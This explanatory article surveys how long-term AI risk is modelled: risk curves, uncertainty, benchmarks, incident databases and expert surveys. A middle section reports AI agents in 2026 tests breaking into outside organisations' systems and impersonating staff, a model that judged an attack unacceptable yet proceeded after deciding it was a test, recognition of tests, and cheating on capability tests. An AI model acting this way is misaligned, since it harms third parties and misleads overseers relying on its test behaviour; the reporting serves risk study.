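# How long-term and societal risks from advanced AI are modelled

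## What does it mean to model an AI risk that unfolds over decades?

AI risk modelling means setting out, step by step, how artificial intelligence could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. Most of the work concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that can perform many kinds of task. The hardest harms to model are those that could affect the whole world, could take decades to arrive and have never happened.

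The techniques for modelling AI risk come from older industries. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large attempt to calculate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Its engineers broke the failure into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities. AI has no settled equivalent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and reported no consensus on good practice, although several laws and codes now call for developers to assess such risks.

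There is more agreement on what a risk model has to contain. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) combines a scenario, which traces the causal path from a source of danger to an injury or loss, with an estimate of how probable and how damaging that path is. The scenario makes clear what the estimate refers to, and the estimate lets people weigh one danger against another.

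### Risk and hazard

Specialists have found "risk" hard to define. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define the term, and that the committee gave up after four years of work.

Kaplan had his own answer by then. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answer is a list. Each row holds a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk R is the whole list:

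R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of an ocean, which is very risky to cross in a rowboat but not in a liner. In AI, a model's skill at writing malicious code is a hazard, but the risk also depends on who can use the model, whom they attack and how well the target has protected itself. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks, so a high score on a test of hacking skill does not by itself measure risk.

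Many textbooks reduce the list to one number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the common version, probability multiplied by consequences, which yields a figure such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths and a certainty of a thousand deaths both come to a thousand expected deaths, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem.

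They preferred a curve, which is built by sorting the rows from least to most damaging and adding up the probabilities, starting with the most damaging row. The running total at each row is the chance of damage at least that bad. The rows must not overlap, or the same event counts twice. A headline forecast such as "a 5% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100" gives a single point on such a curve and leaves out the rest, including the smaller and likelier disasters.

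### What the probabilities mean

A probability can be a frequency, meaning how often something happens over many trials, as with coin tosses or pump failures. It can also be a degree of belief, a number for how confident somebody is, given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick tie belief to frequency with a lottery basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person has that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower, and the person can then use the same scale for a horse race or a war.

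The probability a person assigns to an event depends on what they know. Somebody in Los Angeles once put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Beforehand, the man would have called reaching for his post perfectly safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed, and each would have been reasoning correctly from what they knew. Kaplan and Garrick still hold that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same probability. Evidence about AI risk is thin, and people interpret it through very different background assumptions, so their estimates fall short of that ideal.

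This century happens only once, so the probability of an AI catastrophe during it can only be a degree of belief, like the chance of success that Kaplan assigns to a one-off mission to Mars. But some of the steps leading to a catastrophe may happen many times. For example, criminals send millions of phishing emails, so their success rate is a frequency, even if nobody knows exactly what it is. For such cases, Kaplan recommends stating a degree of belief about the frequency.

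Representing uncertainty about a quantity requires a probability distribution, which sets out the quantity's possible values and how likely each one is. For example, an analyst estimating the share of phishing emails that succeed might put most of the probability between 5% and 20% and a little outside that range, rather than assert a single figure of 10%.

A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model thousands of times, each time drawing a new value for every uncertain input from that input's distribution. The results form a distribution of outcomes, but Touzet and colleagues warn that poor input distributions give poor results.

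### Uncertainty that research can reduce, and uncertainty it cannot

Aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, would remain even with perfect knowledge of a system. A gambler who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next throw. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a gap in knowledge. A gambler who suspects that the die is loaded also has this kind of uncertainty, which throwing the die more times or examining it would settle.

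According to Touzet and colleagues, most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. There is little history to learn from, and outside researchers often cannot inspect the models. Even the developers have no blueprint, because they fit a model's internal workings to data instead of designing them part by part. Research could in principle shrink all of these gaps, but Touzet and colleagues expect them to persist for as long as developers build AI in this way.

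Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty hides information. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and another at 20%. Their average is about 10%, the same as for two experts who both say 10%, but only the first pair has a serious disagreement that more evidence might resolve. Touzet and colleagues borrow a scale of analysis from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that addresses this problem. At the lower levels, an analyst only names the hazard or the worst case. At higher levels, the analyst gives a single best estimate, and then a single risk curve, which still blends chance with ignorance. The top level is a family of curves whose spread shows how far the sources disagree.

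Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it, so even a family of curves assumes more agreement than exists. Jackson and colleagues describe catastrophic AI risk in similar terms, with both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters in dispute. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, arguing that for frontier AI nobody can even list the relevant events, let alone assign them probabilities.

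Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had similarly complained that the dangerous scenarios are the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a row labelled "other" to the list of scenarios and estimating its probability from the years of operation that had passed without such an event. This answer is good for a type of reactor with a long record, but much weaker for a technology that is only a few years old and keeps changing.

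### What changes when the horizon is decades

Engineers usually express probability per unit of time, most often per year. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that risk can mean the probability that a system fails within a given time frame. Yearly figures work well for a power station because the station changes little from one year to the next. That kind of stability is a less reliable assumption the further ahead a model of AI risk extends.

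A model of AI risk that runs to 2100 has to allow for paths of technical progress that could diverge within its first few years. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

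People's use of AI changes too. By the same account, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, and AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. Use on that scale can raise or lower a risk even if nobody improves the software. Defenders also patch their systems, and attackers switch tactics. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models are snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence, and they doubt that a single representative attack can cover even a year, let alone several. Modellers can include this adaptation, but doing so adds many more uncertain inputs. Or they can keep the model simple and rebuild it often, which takes people and money that the field may not have.

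Modellers of long-term AI risk also get little feedback. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records and correct it, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred. A modeller may work a whole career without learning whether a long-range estimate was any good.

### Sudden events and slow accumulation

Over a long horizon, harm can also accumulate gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the decisive route, the catastrophe results from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI system far more capable than people. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this second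 route to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

AI risks also differ in where the harm arises. If a single system fails or a criminal misuses it, an investigator could trace the damage back to its source. Other harms arise across society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues define "passive loss of control" as a situation in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too heavily for decisions and other important functions. This could happen even if every system worked exactly as its maker intended, so testing the systems one at a time would not reveal the problem.

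These distinctions overlap but are not the same. A single flawed system used in every hospital could do slow damage for years, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative route still ends in a sudden collapse. Existing methods are best suited to decisive events with a traceable source. Touzet and colleagues define a risk scenario as a chain of events leading from a single hazard to a concrete harm. Jackson and colleagues cover only catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, leaving out problems such as lost jobs.

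Kaplan and Garrick's three questions still apply to slow harm, but "what can happen?" is awkward to answer when the harm builds up without a distinct event. The modeller has to choose a level of lost income or lost control that counts as the bad outcome, and ask when society might cross it. Kaplan's measure of damage allows for this because it can combine several quantities and change over time.

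### Turning a long-run chance into a yearly one

Suppose that a forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. What is that per year? If the yearly risk p is constant, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all 74 is (1 − p)⁷⁴. That must equal 95%:

(1 − p)⁷⁴ = 0.95, so p = 1 − 0.95^(1/74) ≈ 0.0007

The equivalent constant risk is about 0.07% a year, or roughly one chance in 1,440. This conversion helps compare AI with dangers that people usually quote by the year. Its weakness is that it assumes the risk stays the same every year.

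If the whole 5% risk falls within the first 20 years, perhaps because the danger comes when people first build very capable systems, the yearly risk in that period is about 0.26%. The chance of catastrophe in the first ten years is then 2.5%, compared with 0.7% under the constant rate. If the whole 5% falls within the last 20 years, because damage has to build up first, the first ten years carry no risk. All three cases fit the same overall forecast, but precautions would be needed at quite different times.

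The 5% could express uncertainty about whether the technology is dangerous, rather than a separate risk taken each year. Someone might believe there is a 5% chance that the technology is so dangerous that disaster is almost certain, and a 95% chance that it is harmless. The risks in different years would then not be independent, because they would all depend on which of these is true, and people might find that out well before 2100.

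The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that the annual risk is low. Four years without one would be 99.7% likely if the true risk were 0.07% a year, and still 96% likely if it were about fourteen times higher, at 1% a year.

Leaving out the time horizon is even worse. A 5% risk per year, if constant, compounds to about 98% over 74 years, so "a 5% risk from AI" could describe an unlikely disaster or a nearly certain one. The definition of harm matters as much. Jackson and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Many forecasting studies instead ask about the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which at today's population means over 800 million people. Two forecasters who both give a 5% chance of "catastrophe" may therefore mean very different things. To avoid both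 problems, Jackson and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of passing a specific threshold of harm within a stated period.

Not every method can produce a figure like that, and some are not designed to. In expert surveys, for instance, respondents estimate likelihood directly, while scenario exercises mostly describe what can happen.

| Family of method | Question it answers | Typical output |
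|---|---|---|
| Expert elicitation | How likely do informed people think an outcome is? | Probabilities by a stated date, with the spread between respondents |
| Chains of premises | What would all have to be true for a catastrophe, and how likely is each step given the earlier ones? | One overall probability, obtained by multiplying the steps |
| Engineering risk assessment | By what route could a system or its misuse cause harm, and where could safeguards fail? | Estimated damage per year with a range, or the chance of passing a threshold |
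| Models of slow societal change | How could smaller harms interact and build up? | A causal account or a simulated path over time, often with no probability |
| Economic and game-theoretic models | How do incentives such as profit and rivalry change the risks that people choose to run? | Conditions under which risk rises or falls |
| Scenarios | What could happen, and how would a given plan fare? | Several described futures, usually with no probabilities |

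## What evidence can the models use, and what is missing?

The numbers in an AI risk model come from experiments on AI systems, records of past incidents and expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues would like modellers to combine all three, but they found no settled method for doing so. Each source also measures something different from what a risk model needs.

### Benchmarks and harm

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as hacking exercises, with a rule for scoring them. The score is the share of tasks that an AI system completed under test conditions. A risk model instead needs estimates of the chance that a real attacker using the system would succeed against a defended target, and of the damage that would follow.

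Jackson and colleagues describe some models of AI-assisted cybercrime in which AI can raise four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance that each step of an attack works, and the damage. A hacking benchmark mostly provides evidence about the chance of success. Suppose that 1,000 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000, for a total of $5 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate, the damage rises to $10 million. If AI leaves the success rate unchanged but makes the crime easy enough for ten times as many people to try, the damage rises to $50 million, and the benchmark score might not reflect the increase.

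The modellers asked experts what a given result on two hacking benchmarks would imply for each of these quantities. The link between the measured score and the harm is therefore still a matter of judgement.

Benchmarks also become less informative once they are saturated, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum. The best score on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a system fails at it half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tasks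 give unreliable results above 16 hours, a level that the strongest system on its chart had already reached. Beyond the limit of what a benchmark can measure, a system that only just passes and one that could do far more get nearly the same score, so a risk model that relies on that score cannot reflect further progress.

Some systems can recognise that they are in a test. This matters most for tests of what a system would do, rather than what it can do, because good behaviour in a recognised test may not carry over to ordinary use. A system can also mistake a real setting for a test. In one evaluation in 2026, a configuration error left Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 connected to the real internet. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, reports that the model described its next step in its written reasoning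 as a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that the setting was staged and went ahead.

Cheating can also inflate scores. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions more than 100 solutions in its capability tests that METR judged to be cheating.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted benchmarks built around particular risk scenarios, and they welcomed open-ended exercises that are closer to real conditions. Both should make scores a better guide to harm, but neither will show how many people would attempt an attack or how quickly their victims would adapt.

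### What the incident databases count

Incident records cover events outside the laboratory, but only those that somebody noticed, reported and connected to AI. A risk model needs estimates of how often harm occurs relative to the number of opportunities for it, how severe the harm is, and how much of it AI caused.

The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harms and near misses involving AI in use. By mid-November 2026, its incident numbers had reached at least 1,828. Recent entries include a fake video of a Slovenian surgeon endorsing a parasite remedy and a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan, injuring nobody.

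Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that incidents in this database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That figure is not a reliable growth rate for AI harm, because more use of AI, more press interest and more work by the editors would all raise it. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, gives an example of the editors' work adding to the count. The database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had searched for older local reports there. Some of the other additions describe events from 2021 and 2023. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years keep changing, so even the historical trend is provisional.

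The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to gather cases from the news. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total. Much of the difference comes from what each database includes. The OECD uses "hazard" for any event that could plausibly lead to harm, and in practice this includes warnings. When Elon Musk said in interviews that AI could lead to human extinction, the monitor listed his remarks as a hazard. The total is therefore not a count of the times AI has hurt people. The choice of denominator can also reverse the trend. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

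The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to sort them by cause, type of harm and severity. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents, to see how well people agree before comparing them with the software. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models scored at least as high when compared with the ratings the experts finally agreed on. This is only modest reassurance, because the experts' initial ratings were so far apart and ten incidents is a very small sample. Modellers therefore cannot simply copy severity ratings from a database to fill the severity column of Kaplan and Garrick's list.

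Some harms are also much easier to spot than others. MIT finds that systems for generating images, video or voices account for around half of reported incidents. A fake video circulates in public, where a journalist can find it, but a flawed lending model may reject applicants for years without any of them knowing that AI was involved.

Even a well-documented case can leave AI's part unclear. In South Korea, people used AI tools and plain copy-and-paste to get around the masking on parole records, exposing the personal data of 507 individuals. The OECD's monitor lists the case, but if copy-and-paste would have been enough, AI added nothing to the harm. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Jackson and colleagues found that the standard databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between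 sources, which makes it hard to check a model against past losses.

### AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and, according to IST, found three incidents, across six runs, in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar problem in late July. Willison (2026) quotes its report of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 test attempts, with no known harm.

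More cases followed. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models. The AI Incident Database has a late-October entry about agents that tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff while a safety-testing firm was testing them.

Safety engineers call events like these precursors because they complete part of the path to an accident. Precursors are useful because they happen more often than disasters. In many accounts of how people could lose control of AI, an agent first gets past the limits its operators set. Modellers once had to guess whether this could happen outside a laboratory, and now they know that it can. IST places the July cases at Level 2 on its own 0-to-5 scale of warning levels.

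It is much harder to derive a rate from these cases. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, can't be compared directly with UK AISI's 19 actions in 122 attempts. The second rate appears thousands of times higher, but it counts actions rather than runs, and a single attempt could include several actions. UK AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were not all opportunities for this kind of incident, because a run without a live connection could not have produced one.

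The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted in August that all three cases public at the time came from evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not ordinary commercial use. UK AISI also reported no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and urged caution because its own design choices had played some part in the results. These are good reasons not to apply the test rates to everyday products.

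They are weaker grounds for thinking that nothing has happened elsewhere. *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a statement by India's cybersecurity agency that AI models under test had read confidential records at Indian organisations. None of the victims had noticed, and in every case the AI companies raised the alarm. Hugging Face did detect its own intruders, but IST points out that Hugging Face is an AI company with AI-based defences. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and a modeller should not assume that a typical victim would notice.

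The evidence also depends on which companies report incidents, and a company that publishes more will supply more cases. METR's catalogue, which predates the July cases, covers 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its own models and three were in an OpenAI blog post. These counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

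The 2026 cases provide little evidence about the later steps towards a catastrophe. IST judged that the agents were trying to finish the task at hand and had no broader goal. Before July, METR thought that keeping a rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities agents had shown. The cases provide no data on how an intrusion could lead to mass deaths.

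### What ten years without a catastrophe can show

No AI catastrophe has happened, and statistics puts a limit on what can be learned from that. Suppose again that the yearly risk p is constant and that the years are independent. By the usual convention, a value of p is compatible with the record at 95% confidence if it would produce ten clear years at least 5% of the time. The largest such value comes from

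(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 26%. Fifty such years would lower the limit to 5.8%, and a hundred would lower it to 3.0%. A 5% risk by 2100 corresponds to a constant yearly risk of 0.07%, and lowering the limit that far would take about 4,300 years without a catastrophe.

The 26% figure is only the highest that the clear years do not rule out. That does not make it a sensible estimate, and people have other reasons for thinking the risk higher or lower. Suppose somebody believes that the yearly risk is either 0.1% or 5%, and finds the two equally likely. After ten clear years, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lowers their confidence in the 5% figure from 50% to 38%. Somebody who started with only 10% confidence in it would end at about 6%.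 The two people still disagree, mostly because they started with different levels of confidence.

Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the ten years as equal trials. The AI systems of 2016 could hardly have caused a global catastrophe, so the absence of one that year is not evidence that the systems of 2026 are safe. If only the last two years count, the limit rises from 26% to 78%.

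### Would anyone be left to notice?

Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who looks back over history will find no such event, however high the risk was. This is an observation selection effect, in which some outcomes can never appear in the evidence because they remove the observer. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who rely on the historical record will underestimate the frequency of disasters, such as enormous asteroid impacts, that would have prevented them from existing. In its strongest form, this reasoning implies that ten clear years provide no information about the risk of extinction and so cannot support even the 26% limit.

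The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against this claim in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The disagreement is over whether survival counts as evidence. In Russian roulette, for example, a player might think it equally likely that a six-chamber revolver holds one bullet or five. The player pulls the trigger once and survives. The chance of surviving was 5/6 with one bullet and 1/6 with five, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the gun holds one bullet rises from 50% to 83%. A player who refused to learn from survival would stay at 50%, even though five out of six survivors of this game would have held the gun with one bullet.

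A defender of the selection effect can reply that the player could estimate the odds before the trigger was pulled, whereas nobody existed to estimate the odds of prehistoric asteroid strikes. This reply is weaker for AI, because most people who look back over the last ten years were already alive when they began.

The dispute makes little practical difference to most AI risk models, because ten years is very weak evidence whichever side is right. The effect also applies mainly to models of complete extinction, since a global catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive to record it.

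### Expert judgement as a substitute for data

Modellers have no record of the outcome itself, so they ask experts to estimate its probability. These estimates measure what the experts believe, but the probabilities in a risk model should match how often such events happen. For long-range forecasts, nobody can yet check whether they match.

Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data. Expert judgement therefore depends on the same benchmarks and incident reports that it is supposed to supplement. If ten experts have read the same saturated benchmark and the same news stories, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten separate measurements. Collecting their views properly also takes time, money and an experienced facilitator. Modellers still need experts, because no benchmark or incident record can supply a figure for how well hospitals,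 for example, will defend themselves in 2035.

### Why slow harms have no agreed measure

Experts can only estimate a quantity that somebody has defined, and often nobody has defined one for slow harms to society. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorted the risks discussed in 86 academic works into 13 categories, without judging how plausible the risks were. The categories include the erosion of public trust in institutions, the concentration of power and irreversible changes to human relationships. The taxonomy describes each category in words, without giving a unit of measurement or a level at which the harm begins.

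Possible indicators include surveys of trust and the share of national income that goes to workers, but people would disagree about what each one shows. Lower trust in video might be damage to society or a sensible response to large numbers of fake videos. The workers' share of income can fall mainly because of trade or tax policy rather than AI.

Incident databases record this kind of harm poorly, because an entry usually needs an event and a date. Of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, Atherton placed only five under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. A slow harm may be recorded only when it is linked to a sudden event. For example, the OECD's monitor has an entry on whether Google's Gemini erodes students' critical thinking, but the event it records is a lawsuit by parents from eight US states.

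### The disappearing baseline

To estimate how much harm AI adds, a modeller has to subtract the harm that would have happened without it. Jackson and colleagues warn that this baseline is becoming harder to observe for cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders cannot see, there are fewer attacks that anyone can confidently say were carried out without AI.

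Older data are only a partial guide to what would have happened without AI. Suppose that fraud cost $10 billion a year before chatbots and costs $15 billion now. The amount AI added depends on what fraud would cost now without it, because criminals, banks and police would all have changed their methods anyway. AI added $1 billion if fraud would otherwise have risen to $14 billion, but $8 billion if better bank security would otherwise have cut it to $7 billion. For some tasks, researchers can run experiments that compare participants who have AI with participants who do not.

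Researchers can ask a hundred people to work without AI for a day, but they can't run a trial in which a whole country goes without it for twenty years. They can compare places that adopted AI at different speeds, although those places also differ in other ways, and false stories and job losses spread across borders. Measurements from before AI was widely used would at least provide a baseline, but researchers can't go back and collect the missing ones.

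## What do experts and forecasters estimate, and how are they asked?

Because the record has so many gaps, many published figures on long-term AI risk come from asking people what they think. Their answers seem inconsistent at first. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median 10% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something about as bad. In mid-2026, experts on a standing panel gave only a 5% chance to a smaller disaster, the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100. Another group, in late 2025, thought that 18 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

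The estimates differ partly because respondents disagree. But the studies also used different questions, respondents and methods of combining answers, and those choices can change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

### Surveying everyone who published

In a one-off survey, the organisers send the same questions to everyone in a chosen population and summarise the responses they receive. Respondents do not see each other's answers, and nobody asks them to reconsider. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers this way four times since 2016.

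AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which the group carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake.

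In the best-known question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The general version has no deadline. It also covers futures in which everybody survives but humanity has permanently lost control of its affairs, so the 10% median is not an estimate of extinction alone.

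Nine in ten of those invited never answered, and their views could differ from those of the people who did. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely than others to take part in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. This kind of check can compare recorded traits, but not the opinions of people who didn't respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that these surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Researchers who are worried about AI may also be more likely to reply, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

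It also matters who is surveyed. AI Impacts thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its list. A conference paper on machine learning is also better evidence that someone knows the field than that they can judge how governments or economies would cope with the results.

### The same question in other words

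AI Impacts has always asked about the arrival of very capable AI in two ways. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when machines could fully automate every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

In surveys, AI researchers have always expected machines to master every task long before labor is fully automated. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round, put a 50% chance of machines mastering every task 45 years away, and a 50% chance of full automation 122 years away. In the 2024 round, the dates were 2042 and 2098, which narrowed the gap from 77 years to 56. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and phrasing probably explain part of it.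 Quoting only one of the two dates makes the forecasts seem more or less alarming, depending on which is chosen.

The extinction question has held up better across different wordings. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the 2023 survey asked about outcomes of this kind in four ways. Three versions had a median of 5% and one had 10%. The 10% version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability should be lower than the general figure, not twice as high. Different people answered the different versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe.

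The way a question is asked can have far larger effects. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting methods, surveyed members of the public as part of its work on a 2022 tournament. People who had to give a percentage put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at a median of 5%. People who had to answer in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events such as a lightning strike, put it at about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

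Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether the experts' estimates could be just as sensitive to how the question was asked. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought the effect would be weaker for them, because most experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. One reader replied that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates a thousandfold. The public survey also changed both the answer format and the examples on the page, so it cannot show which of them affected the estimates.

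Portfolio mentions a separate survey that put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main worry. This is compatible with a median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey, since a person can give a disaster a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something more likely. AI Impacts' respondents did so when they rated scenarios for the next thirty years. 83% found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

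### Median, mean and odds

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median is the middle answer, 2%. The mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 12.6%, and most of it comes from the forecaster who said 50%.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The method multiplies the n forecasters' odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

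G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

p = G / (1 + G)

For the five forecasters, G is about 0.030 and p is about 2.9%.

Extreme answers affect these summaries differently. If the most worried forecaster moves from 50% to 90%, the mean rises from 12.6% to 20.6% and the geometric figure from 2.9% to 4.4%, while the median stays at 2%. If the least worried forecaster moves from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric figure drops to about 0.7%. A single answer of exactly zero would make the geometric figure zero.

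No single way of summarising a group's forecasts is correct for every purpose. The mean is appropriate if each forecaster is equally likely to have the right probability, and it suits a reader who does not want to ignore a worried minority. The geometric mean of odds gives substantial weight to the difference between forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, which barely affects the mean. The median is less affected by unusually high or low answers, and most of the studies here report it first.

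The median also has a weakness. Because people like round numbers, it can jump when only a few answers change. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If 49% had, the median would have been below 10%, quite possibly at the next popular answer, 5%. A fairly small number of respondents moving to 10% or above would have been enough to produce the reported doubling from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, so it need not mean that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

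### Anonymous rounds

In the Delphi method, experts communicate through a coordinator. Each expert first gives ratings and reasons alone. The coordinator then shares the group's anonymous answers, the experts revise their own, and the cycle repeats. Anonymity stops prominent experts from dominating the discussion, and sharing reasons lets experts learn of points they overlooked.

In late 2025, MIT and the University of Queensland led a three-round Delphi study of 24 categories of AI risk, with 272 experts from 37 countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results. Experts rated severity and likelihood only for the risks they knew about. The severity scale ran from one (negligible) to five (catastrophic).

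IDM, an Australian trade publication, reports that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks were more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. When they assumed that the world had adopted cost-effective countermeasures, their estimates fell for every risk, but five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

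The definition explains much of this, because it includes a money threshold. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses without threatening civilisation. A risk such as unemployment could plausibly cross the threshold without killing anybody.

Readers also can't add up the probabilities of the 18 risks, because the categories overlap heavily. An AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could count under both weapons and cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but could be not much above 10% if most of the categories described the same few events.

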